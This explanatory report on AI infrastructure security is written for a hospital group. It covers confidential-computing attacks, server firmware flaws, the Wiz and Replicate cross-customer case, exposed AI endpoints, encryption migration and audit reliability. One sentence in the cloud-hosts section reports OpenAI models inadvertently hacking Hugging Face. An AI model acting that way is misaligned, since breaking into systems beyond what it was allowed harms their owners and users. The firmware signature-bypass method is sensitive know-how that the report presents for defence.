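The whole arrangement is called *confidential computing*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists what this protects during use: prompts, generated text, intermediate results and the model's weights. If the hospital group's cloud company offered it, the company's administrators could no longer simply read the drafts that the checking model examines.

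Some information still leaks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that the system encrypts the contents of certain control messages between CPU and GPU but not the details of how they queue. Closed components also make the rest of the system hard for outsiders to check.

### Breaking it with cheap hardware

In 2025 researchers defeated these protections with home-made *interposers*, circuit boards that sit between a server's memory module and its slot. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the Battering RAM attack, says its interposer costs less than 50 euros. A second attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory and costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

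*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server CPUs encrypt memory. The encrypted value depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, memory address, data)

The CPU's memory encryption turns the same data into the same ciphertext if the key and address stay the same. An attacker watching the memory can therefore see when a value repeats and eventually work out secrets from the pattern. NVIDIA avoids this on the link between CPU and GPU by mixing in a number that changes with every message. The CPU's memory encryption has no such number, and adding one requires new hardware.

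TEE.fail can recover the key that a CPU uses to sign its attestation reports. With that key, a dishonest operator could pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one, and the hospital's software would send it patients' data. SecurityWeek reports that this breaks GPU attestation too, because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machines.

Intel (2025) responded that its product's protections had never covered such physical attacks. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", yet their stated goals include stopping memory interposers from leaking data. Such an interposer is hard to call sophisticated, because a hobbyist can build one for under $1,000.

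*TEE Anchor* points out that a well-guarded data centre makes these attacks harder, because someone has to open the server. But the guards work for the cloud company, and customers buy confidential computing partly to avoid trusting that company. The technology therefore protects better against other customers and remote intruders than against the operator. Guards also don't stop attacks that need only software, such as the one in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracts a root secret from an older AMD server chip.

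### The computer inside the server

Nearly every server contains a second, smaller computer called a *baseboard management controller*. It has its own firmware and network connection, and it stays on when the server is off. Technicians, or an attacker who takes over the controller, can use it to restart the server, install updates and view the screen remotely.

In March 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in controller software from AMI, a firmware company that supplies many server makers. The flaw let an attacker skip the login and take control of the server. CISA later confirmed that attackers were using it, according to The Stack, but their identity is not public. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* recounts an earlier case, ILObleed, in which someone installed malicious firmware on servers' controllers.

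A flaw in Supermicro's controllers took three attempts to fix. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how his colleagues at the security company Binarly defeated the firmware signature check. The firmware file contains a table listing its parts and where each one starts. The controller used this table to decide which parts to check, but an attacker could edit the table because it came from the uploaded file. Binarly moved some of the genuine code to an empty part of the file, changed the table to point there, and put its own code in the original place. The controller checked the genuine code, found a valid signature and then ran Binarly's code.

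Supermicro released a fix after the first disclosure in January 2025, but Binarly bypassed it. Binarly also bypassed the fixes for two more flaws disclosed that September. The January 2026 fixes worked because the controller now accepts the important parts only in fixed places. On one of the boards Binarly tested, its attack had succeeded even with the root-of-trust feature switched on, because the feature relied on a check that examined the wrong code.

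Ivanov found two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on one board the new check runs in a less protected part of the controller, where an attacker with full control of the controller could disable it. In its notice, Supermicro rates the attack as requiring high privileges. But Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that an attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the file.

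Many owners leave controllers exposed to the internet. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, found more than 86,000 of them, TechSpot reported in August 2026. About 75,000 had a flaw from 2013 that gives attackers a scrambled copy of the password, which they can try to crack offline. Another group, Lava, counted 36,000 with the same flaw, according to Plumb (2026) in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*. Moore also scanned 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks and found a critical flaw in nearly 29 per cent.

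Moore found that some HPE servers ship with eight-digit passwords, which have 10^8 possibilities. A machine that tested a billion guesses a second would try them all in a tenth of a second. A password of twelve random letters and digits has 62^12 possibilities, and the same machine would need about 100,000 years to try them all.

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most server makers use in the firmware that starts the main processor. The flaw lets an attacker run code before the usual startup protections are in place. The researchers who found it had planned not to disclose it until January 2027, but AMI published a fix in September 2026, and attackers can study that fix. Each server maker now has to prepare and distribute its own update. Since the flaw is in a networking component,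 owners may want to turn off network booting wherever they don't use it.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerator buyers

SL5 is the top level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. In version 0.1 of their draft standard, from March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues ask AI companies to influence accelerators long before they buy them. Contracts should require:

- a root of trust with a built-in identity, and attestation
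- memory isolation that the accelerator controls by itself
- encrypted links between accelerators
- a check that all code has an approved signature before it runs
- protection against physical tampering

The buyer has to raise these requirements before *tapeout*, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory, because nobody can add a missing circuit afterwards.

When the chips arrive, the buyer tests a sample. The tests should confirm that the rest of the server can't read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a good way to check whether a feature works in that model of chip, since a design fault would appear in any sample. It is much worse at finding a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 were altered and the buyer tested 50, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of picking any of the altered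 ones, and the tests might not reveal the change.

The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Few hospitals own the equipment for this, but the NIST control that the requirement is based on lists some warning signs that are cheaper to check, such as a change in packaging, specifications, factory or seller.

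Buyers should use lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers to keep out counterfeits. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, but private companies can use it only when working as government contractors. The lists help against dishonest middlemen but do little about an intruder at a listed manufacturer.

### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators fall short of the draft in three ways. Blackwell depends on the CPU to isolate memory and check code. Makers don't promise to stop physical attacks, though NVIDIA claims to stop basic ones. No current chip prevents a *composition attack*, in which somebody combines several permitted operations to leak data. For example, a program allowed to copy numbers into a results file and export the file could copy the model's weights there a few at a time, and every step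 would look legitimate.

One suggested way to deal with composition is to check the order of operations, as Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does without relying on the CPU. Another is for a company to merge operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, which needs no help from the chip maker but takes more engineering.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, is now in production. The table compares what each generation encrypts.

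| Generation | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
| Rubin | Yes | Yes, across a rack of 72 |

The Rubin figure is from VentureBeat. Rubin improves security for anyone running a very large model, because the model's data can stay encrypted as it moves around the whole rack. But Blackwell already encrypted links between GPUs, so those links were not one of the three gaps.

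The GPUs may still depend on the CPU's security, though in a different way. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* covers a briefing in which NVIDIA described a protected area that includes the CPU as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA makes both chips in this platform, so the buyer has one fewer company to trust, but a compromised CPU could still undermine the GPUs' security. TEE.fail's interposer was built for standard DDR5 modules, and Rubin's CPU uses a different type of memory, so it probably wouldn't fit. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether the same data at the same address still produces the same ciphertext, since that matters more than whether the interposer fits.

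Attestation also gets harder as systems grow. In a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA discussed the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. If one switch fails the check, the customer has to decide whether to reject the whole rack.

### Checks that an ordinary deployer can make

The hospital group can control where it buys its servers, though it can't influence the design of their chips. It should use resellers that the maker lists as authorised, and ask the maker to confirm each serial number when the servers arrive. It can also look at how a reseller handles security fixes. For example, *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), a page from the server seller Thomas-Krenn, explains a controller flaw and directs customers to the updates for Thomas-Krenn's products.

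The group also needs a *firmware baseline*, a list of the oldest version it will accept for each type of equipment. For the Supermicro board X12STW-F, Ivanov gives 01.08.08 as the version with the working fix. NVIDIA publishes minimum versions for confidential computing on its GPUs. Engineers should check every server against the list each month and after every repair, because a replacement board may arrive with old firmware. They should also check whether each machine allows its firmware to be rolled back to an older version. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warns that a flaw in the security processor of some AMD chips could reappear if somebody with physical access did this.

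The group can require attestation before sending data to rented accelerators. Its own software, running outside the cloud company's control, would hold the decryption key and release it only if the attestation report came from a genuine chip with firmware that met the baseline. The software should also reject chips in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but exposes performance counters that can reveal what a program is doing. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, so the group would have some choice of host.

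Management controllers need a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. Moore also recommends isolating the controllers from each other, so that a compromised one can't attack the rest. He advises using long passwords and, where possible, turning off IPMI, the old remote-management protocol behind the 2013 flaw. His free scanner, OOBscan, checks for the weaknesses he found. The hospital group could run it in an afternoon, which would probably improve its security more than focusing on hidden chips.

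Secure disposal costs little if the owner plans for it. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to retire old servers and drives, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The hospital group should encrypt every drive from its first day and destroy the keys when it retires the machine. It should also clear the management controller, which may hold passwords that work on other servers, and check the serial numbers on the disposal company's certificate against its own inventory.

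### When the buyer cannot walk away

So few companies make AI chips that a buyer often can't refuse a bad product, although all this advice assumes it can. In the notice at the end of Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, NVIDIA rejects customers' own general terms and does not warrant its products as suitable for medical equipment. A hospital group that wanted better terms would have to negotiate a separate agreement, but it buys far too little for NVIDIA to need its business.

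Changing the brand of server may not help much either. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all build boot firmware from EDK II, so servers from different makers could have the same flaw.

Smaller buyers benefit from the work of larger ones. The cloud company CoreWeave has a team that attacks its own equipment to find weaknesses, and Supermicro credits that team with discovering a flaw in Supermicro's controller firmware. Every owner of an affected board can install the resulting fix. Common standards could also help smaller buyers, because a maker can ignore one hospital's requirements more easily than a list that most of its customers use. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, gives basic recommendations for AI data centres, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that regulators have often adopted NIST's security guidance.

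The group can also rely less on accelerators. Its checking model is small, so it might run acceptably on the ordinary processors in the hospital's own servers. Checking drafts would take longer, and the group would still have to trust Intel or AMD and patch the servers' firmware. But the group could choose between several makers, and the cloud company would no longer receive the drafts.

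## Cloud hosts and network equipment

If the hospital group moves its checking model from rented accelerators to its own servers, it has to take over the cloud company's work, from guarding the machines to updating their firmware. Cloud companies call the way they divide this work with customers *shared responsibility*.

### Who does which job

Contracts differ, but the division usually looks like this:

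| Job | Hosted model | Rented accelerators | Self-run server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and machines | Host | Host | Hospital |
| Update the firmware | Host | Host | Hospital |
| Keep customers apart | Host | Host | Not needed |
| Update the operating system | Host | Hospital | Hospital |
| Update the program that runs the model | Host | Hospital | Hospital |
| Keep activity logs | Both | Both | Hospital |
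| Decide who may use the model, and with what data | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

Problems often arise when a security task needs both the host and the customer. If a thief uses a key stolen from the hospital to send requests to the model host, the host can see the extra requests, but only the hospital knows whether its doctors are sending them. Each may assume that the other is watching. Many hosts keep detailed logs only if the customer turns them on, and delete them after a set time, so a hospital that investigates a leak two months later may find no records.

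Fixing a flaw in a rented accelerator can require the cloud company to update the chip's firmware and the hospital to update the driver, the program that lets the operating system use the chip. If only one of them acts, the flaw may remain. The contract should therefore specify who makes each update, and each side should name a contact.

### When one customer can reach another

In 2024 the security company Wiz showed how separation between customers could fail at Replicate, a service that runs AI models. Replicate let customers upload a model in a *container*, a package that includes the code to run it. Wiz uploaded a container with code Wiz had written, and Replicate's system ran it. The container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own programs, which had already logged in to a queue of requests from many customers. Wiz inserted commands into that open connection, so it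 needed no password. An attacker could have used this method to read other customers' prompts and change the answers they received. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used it.

Each customer had its own container, but customers shared a queue. A buyer that asked only whether it would get its own machine would have missed the problem. Even confidential computing protects a request in a shared queue only if the customer has encrypted it so that only the protected machine can decrypt it.

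Different hosts can also have the same weakness. In 2025 Wiz described a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many AI clouds use to give containers access to accelerators. With a three-line build file, a malicious container could take control of the whole machine, including other customers' work on it.

Hosts also suffer break-ins that don't start with a customer. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that also runs models for customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner.

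### AI servers open to the internet

A hospital that runs its own model server has to set up the login itself. Programs such as Ollama and vLLM make it easy to run a model, and *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the people who install them often have little security training. An outsider who finds a server without a login can use its expensive chips for free, and may be able to copy or alter the models. Some tools for building AI workflows can also run code, so an outsider who gets into one could take over the machine.

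*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI *endpoints*, addresses where a program accepts requests. Only about 735 of these (2 per cent) had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes visitors log in before the web server passes on any request. Mysterium VPN sells virtual private networks, which encrypt internet traffic, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about exposure.

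The scan checked whether outsiders could reach an endpoint and whether this type of login protected it. The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open to anyone, because a program may accept the first request and require a password or key later. Some endpoints may also have been test machines, or decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A scan from the internet can't reach servers behind a firewall, so the 2 per cent figure can't be used to estimate the share of all AI servers that have a login.

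Sending a prompt is a stronger test, because an answer proves that a stranger can use the model. Intruder, which sells security scanning, ran this test by sending "Hello" to exposed Ollama servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a more cautious scan of servers that provide tools to agents. Censys asked each server to list its tools but never ran one, so it learned what a stranger could see but not whether the tools worked.

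The hospital's engineers can safely use the stronger test on their own server by sending it a prompt from a phone that isn't on the hospital's network. They could also run AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner built by Yang and colleagues, which has rules for more than 1,400 known flaws in AI software. General-purpose scanners often don't detect these programs or can't parse their unusual version numbers.

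### What a compromised network device gives an attacker

A *router* passes traffic between networks. Whoever controls it can see which machines communicate, read anything unencrypted and redirect traffic. A *firewall* decides which connections to allow, so an intruder who controls the hospital's firewall can remove the limits on where the LiteLLM gateway may send data. Some firewalls also decrypt traffic to inspect it, which would expose patients' notes to the intruder. A *remote-access device* lets staff and suppliers log in from elsewhere. An intruder who controls it can collect their passwords and log in later as one of them.

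The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes attackers who combined several of these methods. They took over Cisco routers and the servers that check administrators' logins, captured traffic, collected credentials and suppressed security logs. Engineers who rely on a router's logs should therefore compare them with records from other machines, and treat a router that stops sending logs as a possible break-in.

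When a serious flaw is found in network equipment, its owner has to look for intruders as well as install the update. *Attackers Breach US Agency via Cisco Firepower and Secure Firewall Devices* (Apostol, 2026) reports that attackers entered a US agency through its firewalls and kept their access for months. CISA ordered civilian agencies to investigate their own Cisco firewalls.

Network equipment can arrive unsafe, become unsafe when its maker stops supporting it, or stay unsafe after a failed fix. Routers from the Chinese maker ZBT shipped with two implants that let outsiders run commands with full control, without logging in (The Hacker News, *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access*, 2026). Owners of SonicWall's older Gen 6 firewalls will get no fixes, even for critical flaws (The Hacker News, *SonicWall Warns Gen 6 Firewalls Won't Get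 Security Patches*, 2026). Zyxel had to repair a flaw in its GS1900 network switches a second time after researchers showed that the first patch didn't stop the attack (The Hacker News, *Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution*, 2026).

### The break-in at F5

A break-in at an equipment maker can put all its customers at risk. F5 makes BIG-IP, a product that distributes traffic among servers and often decrypts it. *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access* reports that F5 discovered the intruders on 9 August 2025. F5 told the public in October, about nine weeks later, after the US Justice Department had approved a delay.

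The intruders took parts of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed, and details of how some customers had configured their systems. Having the source code makes it easier to find new flaws. F5 said the stolen files contained no critical or remotely exploitable flaws, according to TechRadar's *'Significant' threat to US networks after hackers stole F5 source code*. F5 also found no sign that the intruders had altered its code or build systems, and Computer Weekly reports that two outside security companies, NCC Group and IOActive, confirmed this. The known harm was therefore theft, whereas in the SolarWinds attack customers installed malicious code.

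Customers still had urgent work to do. Heise's *Data theft at network provider F5* reports that administrators had to apply dozens of patches. US government agencies also had to report to CISA by 29 October. F5 replaced its software-signing keys, and a researcher quoted by ITPro advised looking more closely at software signed with the old ones. If the intruders had stolen an old key, they could have used it to make malware look like a genuine F5 product. Customers whose configurations were stolen also needed to change any passwords or keys in them.

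Owners of Fortinet devices faced a similar job in 2026, after login details for many of the devices leaked. Sophos, a competitor of Fortinet, advised them to list their Fortinet devices, end all remote sessions and reset the credentials. A hospital could practise these steps before it needs to do them in a hurry.

### Two encryptors from different makers

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires AI companies to encrypt traffic between their facilities twice. At each end of a link, the company installs two *inline encryptors* (devices that encrypt everything passing through them) in series, and the two must come from different makers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar "Rule of Two" for commercial products that protect classified information.

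If the first encryptor has a flaw, the second one's encryption still protects the traffic on the public line. If an attacker controls the second, they see only traffic that the first has already encrypted. Buying the two devices from different makers reduces the chance that one mistake in firmware, chip design or key handling affects both.

Suppose each device has a 5 per cent chance in a year of a flaw that lets an attacker undo its encryption. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. Now suppose the two makers use the same encryption library, and the library accounts for one of those five percentage points. The chance that both fail becomes:

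0.01 + 0.04² ≈ 0.012

That is about 1.2 per cent, more than four times as high. The rates are invented, but shared libraries are a real problem. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, affected products from many makers at once. Two encryptors can also fail together if they share a chip, administrator's password or encryption method. A buyer should therefore compare the encryptors' bills of materials as well as their brand names.

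The second encryptor also makes outages more likely. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time and the link stops whenever one fails, going from two devices to four raises expected downtime from about 18 hours a year to 35. NIST warns that diverse equipment is harder to manage, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the most capable governments.

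Few hospitals need four encryptors on every link. The notes software can encrypt its own traffic, and the network supplier can encrypt the link between sites, which gives two layers at little extra cost. The hospital should still check whether both layers use the same encryption library or method.

### Encryption that the owner can replace

A flaw in an encryption method can also affect every product that uses it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in some of the encryption methods used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so products have to switch to another method because correcting their code won't help. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will move critical systems sooner.

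They have not named the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Many secure websites use these curves to set up the secret key for each visit. Valsorda is a cryptography engineer and his reasoning is plausible, but he is relying on the official advice without access to the discoveries.

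The replacements are *post-quantum* methods, which should resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. NIST published its main standards for them in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Separately, Anthropic had just published results on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST (2026) assessed those results, remains confident in its standards and urges organisations to switch faster, starting with high-risk systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic agrees its results give no practical way to break the standards, but is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

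A buyer should therefore ask for these methods now and for a way to replace them later, which engineers call *cryptographic agility*. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, shows how often the advice has changed. In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA, an older method, to elliptic curves. Ten years later it told those that hadn't moved to save their money for post-quantum methods. Even a post-quantum method may not last. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method.

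Cryptographic agility depends partly on the hardware. NSA (2026) advises buyers to make sure equipment has enough memory and processing power for future cryptographic methods. A common version of ML-KEM has a public key of 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a popular elliptic curve, so a small device may not have room. The keys that check a device's firmware can be impossible to change after purchase, so the buyer has to settle the requirements for them before signing the contract.

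Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, while most people don't need to keep their shopping history secret for that long. A hospital's needs are closer to the NSA's, because a newborn's records may remain sensitive for a lifetime. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the encryption method is broken. If a router bought in 2027 lasts seven years, and the last records it carries must stay secret for another 30, its encryption has to hold until 2064. The hospital should therefore first replace the methods that keep records secret in transit.

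Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare are among the companies that backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement gives no dates, so the hospital has to get them from each supplier. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", so the group has time to plan and test the work.

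### Questions for hosts and network suppliers

The hospital group can ask its model host and cloud company:

- Which machines, queues, caches and logs do we share with other customers?
- When did an outside tester last try to get from one customer's account into another's, and may we read the report?
- What do you record about the use of our keys, how long do you keep it, and who gets the alert if something looks wrong?
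- How soon will you tell us about a break-in, even if you think it didn't reach our data?
- On what date will all our connections use ML-KEM? The hospital's engineers can check the answer by connecting and looking at which method the two sides choose.

It can ask its network supplier:

- Until what date will the maker fix critical flaws in each device?
- Who checks that a fix stops the original attack?
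- Which of your staff and subcontractors can log in to our equipment, and from where?
- How would you detect an intruder who had turned off a router's logs?
- If a thief stole the maker's signing keys, how would our devices stop accepting them?
- Can an update replace every encryption method in the device, including the one that checks its firmware? If not, who pays for new hardware when a method fails?

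## How far certificates, questionnaires and scans can be trusted

The hospital group can ask its suppliers all these questions, but it has to decide whether to believe the answers. A supplier may lie, or the person who fills in the form may not know the truth, so buyers also ask for audits, certificates and test results.

### Who produces the proof and who pays

A *SOC 2 report* is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, runs STAR for AI, a public register of AI services. The register uses the alliance's list of security measures, the AI Controls Matrix.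 In a *penetration test*, hired specialists try to break into a system.

The table gives typical arrangements, which vary from one contract to another.

| Proof | Who produces it | Who pays | What they examine | Age | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Supplier | Supplier, in staff time | Whatever the supplier chooses to check | New when sent | Anything the supplier doesn't know or won't admit |
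| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accounting firm | Supplier | A sample of records from 3 to 12 months | Up to a year or more | Other products, and often the supplier's own suppliers |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | Supplier | A sample of how the supplier manages security | Up to three years, with yearly checks | The test results |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Certification body | Supplier | A sample of how the supplier manages AI | The same | Most technical security |
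| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Supplier | Supplier | The same as a questionnaire | Since the last update | Any outside audit |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Outside auditor | Supplier | AI security controls, on top of an ISO or SOC 2 audit | As for that audit | Services outside the audit |
| Penetration test | Hired testers | Usually the supplier | The systems the supplier names, for days or weeks | Stale after a major change | Everything off limits |
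| Outside scan | Rating company | Usually the buyer | Machines visible from the internet | Days or weeks | Internal systems and staff |
| Direct inspection | Buyer | Buyer | Whatever the buyer picks | Current | Everything else |

An auditor has a reason to please the supplier that pays it. Financial audits have the same weakness, which accountants' independence rules are meant to limit. Companies that sell audit-preparation software can make the problem worse. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes arrangements in which such a company sends clients to an auditor, sets the price of the audit or fixes the deadline. An auditor that gets most of its work this way could lose that work if it criticises too many clients. The hospital group should ask each supplier how it found its auditor and who set the fee.

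### Questionnaires and the STAR register

A questionnaire is cheap and can cover subjects that a standard audit may miss, such as which outside tools run in a build pipeline. But often nobody checks the answers. In *Delve*, a customer of the audit-preparation company Delve, writing as DeepDelver (2026), describes using its software to fill in buyers' questionnaires. The software answered about 70 per cent of the questions, using standard policies that the customer had adopted but not carried out. The answers listed a 200-hour penetration test and regular practice at restoring backups, neither of which the customer had done. Some buyers never looked at the customer's security documents. Others wanted to see the penetration test report, and the customer lost several deals while trying to do the missing work.

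The hospital group can ask for the evidence behind a few answers. Suppose 10 of a supplier's 100 answers are false. If the group demands proof of 10 answers picked at random, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them is false. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to check five to ten of their own claims this way. The group can usually believe an unfavourable answer without proof, because a supplier has little reason to invent a weakness.

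At Level 1 of STAR for AI, a supplier publishes its answers to a standard questionnaire. It can earn an extra badge if software scores the answers well, but no outsider audits them. Publishing the answers makes them slightly more trustworthy, because the supplier's employees and competitors can spot false ones.

Level 2 is stronger, though its requirements have changed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a supplier originally needed an ISO 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire, so an outside auditor might never have examined its AI security controls. In March 2026, the alliance published rules for auditors who check those controls directly. The alliance's guide *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (October 2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification. A buyer should therefore check the date of a Level 2 listing and which audit it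 is based on.

### What an ISO certificate covers

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside body found a working system for identifying security risks and deciding who deals with them. The certified organisation largely chooses its own controls and lists them in a *statement of applicability*. The certificate may be a single page, so the hospital group should ask for this statement and check which offices and products the certificate covers.

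A company can apparently hold a respected security certificate without doing some of the basics. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's technology department, surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, a government scheme built on five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates. Of these organisations, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers were self-reported.

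ISO 42001 is even less direct evidence of security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* treats it as proof that a management system exists, and uses the AI Controls Matrix to add specific security controls. A model host could have good procedures for approving new uses of AI and still store customers' requests in a badly protected shared queue.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

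There is no SOC 2 certification, although many suppliers advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The AICPA, the American accountants' body, sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. Its vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report is an opinion, which a licensed accountant must sign, and that two reports can cover quite different things. The hospital group therefore needs the full report, not just a badge on a website. Suppliers normally share the report only under a confidentiality agreement.

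Suppose the model host sends its Type 2 report. The report starts with the auditor's opinion and a statement in which the host's managers vouch for the report's accuracy. The host then describes its system. The longest part lists the host's controls, with the auditor's tests of each one and the results. The host may add comments at the end.

The group should first check the scope of the host's audit report. An auditor can examine up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and correctly). If the host chose only security, the report will contain little about outages. The report must also cover the service the hospital uses. A report on the host's chat website may not apply to the API that the notes assistant calls.

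The audit period matters too. If it ran from January to June and the group reads the report in December, the report doesn't cover the past five months. The host may offer a *bridge letter*, which states that nothing important has changed since June. The host writes this letter itself, so it is no stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer.

The *exceptions*, the cases where a control failed, come next. For example, the auditor might have checked 25 people who left the company and found that two could still log in a week later. The group should find out whether either account could reach customers' data and what the host did about it. Serious exceptions can lead the auditor to give a *qualified* opinion, which means part of the system fell short.

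A report without exceptions can still miss failures. If a hosting company mishandled 5 per cent of staff departures, an auditor who picked 25 departures at random would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.95^25) of picking none of the mishandled ones. Checking the accounts also gives stronger evidence than only asking staff whether they delete old ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed audits may rely too heavily on asking staff.

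The host's own suppliers are called *subservice organisations*. Auditors often *carve out* these suppliers, meaning they don't test the suppliers' controls. If the host rents its machines from a cloud company that the auditor carved out, the hospital also needs the cloud company's report.

Finally, the report lists controls the customer must carry out. The host may assume that the hospital cancels access keys when engineers leave. If the hospital doesn't, a former engineer could keep using the service even though every control at the host worked.

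### Penetration tests and inspections

A penetration test can find problems that an audit of records would miss, but its value depends on what the testers were allowed to attack and how long they had. The hospital group should ask for the dates, the targets, the number of hours and the results of any retest after repairs.

Some suppliers call an automated scan a penetration test. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the testers had received the whole fee, they would have earned $30 an hour, implausibly little for specialists. DeepDelver's company received a scan for known flaws instead, and Delve told it the scan was sufficient.

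In a direct inspection, the buyer chooses which evidence to examine. For example, the buyer can trace a recent software release back to its source code, or try to open another customer's notes from a labeller's account. Such a check takes an hour or two and leaves the supplier little room to hide a problem. But it covers only one control on one day, and a large supplier may refuse to let a small customer do it.

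### The Delve affair

In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. The sender also accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve's chief executive admitted the leak but called the accusation false and assured customers that their reports were valid. DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files in March 2026.

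The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same clumsy sentence about cloud equipment. That alone proves little, because companies with similar systems could start from the same template, and Delve says it supplies only standard templates. The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor's conclusion was that no key staff role had changed significantly during the period, so the control for announcing such changes could not be tested. Suppose each company had a 90 per cent chance of getting through its three months without such a change. The chance that all 259 did so is:

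0.9^259 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−12

That is about one in 700 billion. Even if the chance for each company were 99 per cent, the combined chance would be only about 7 per cent. DeepDelver also found reports that contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system.

This evidence has weaknesses. DeepDelver is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer who admits to adopting policies that the company knew were untrue. If the leaked files were drafts, as Delve said, auditors may have done real tests and corrected the text before they signed, though they would have had to correct a great deal of it.

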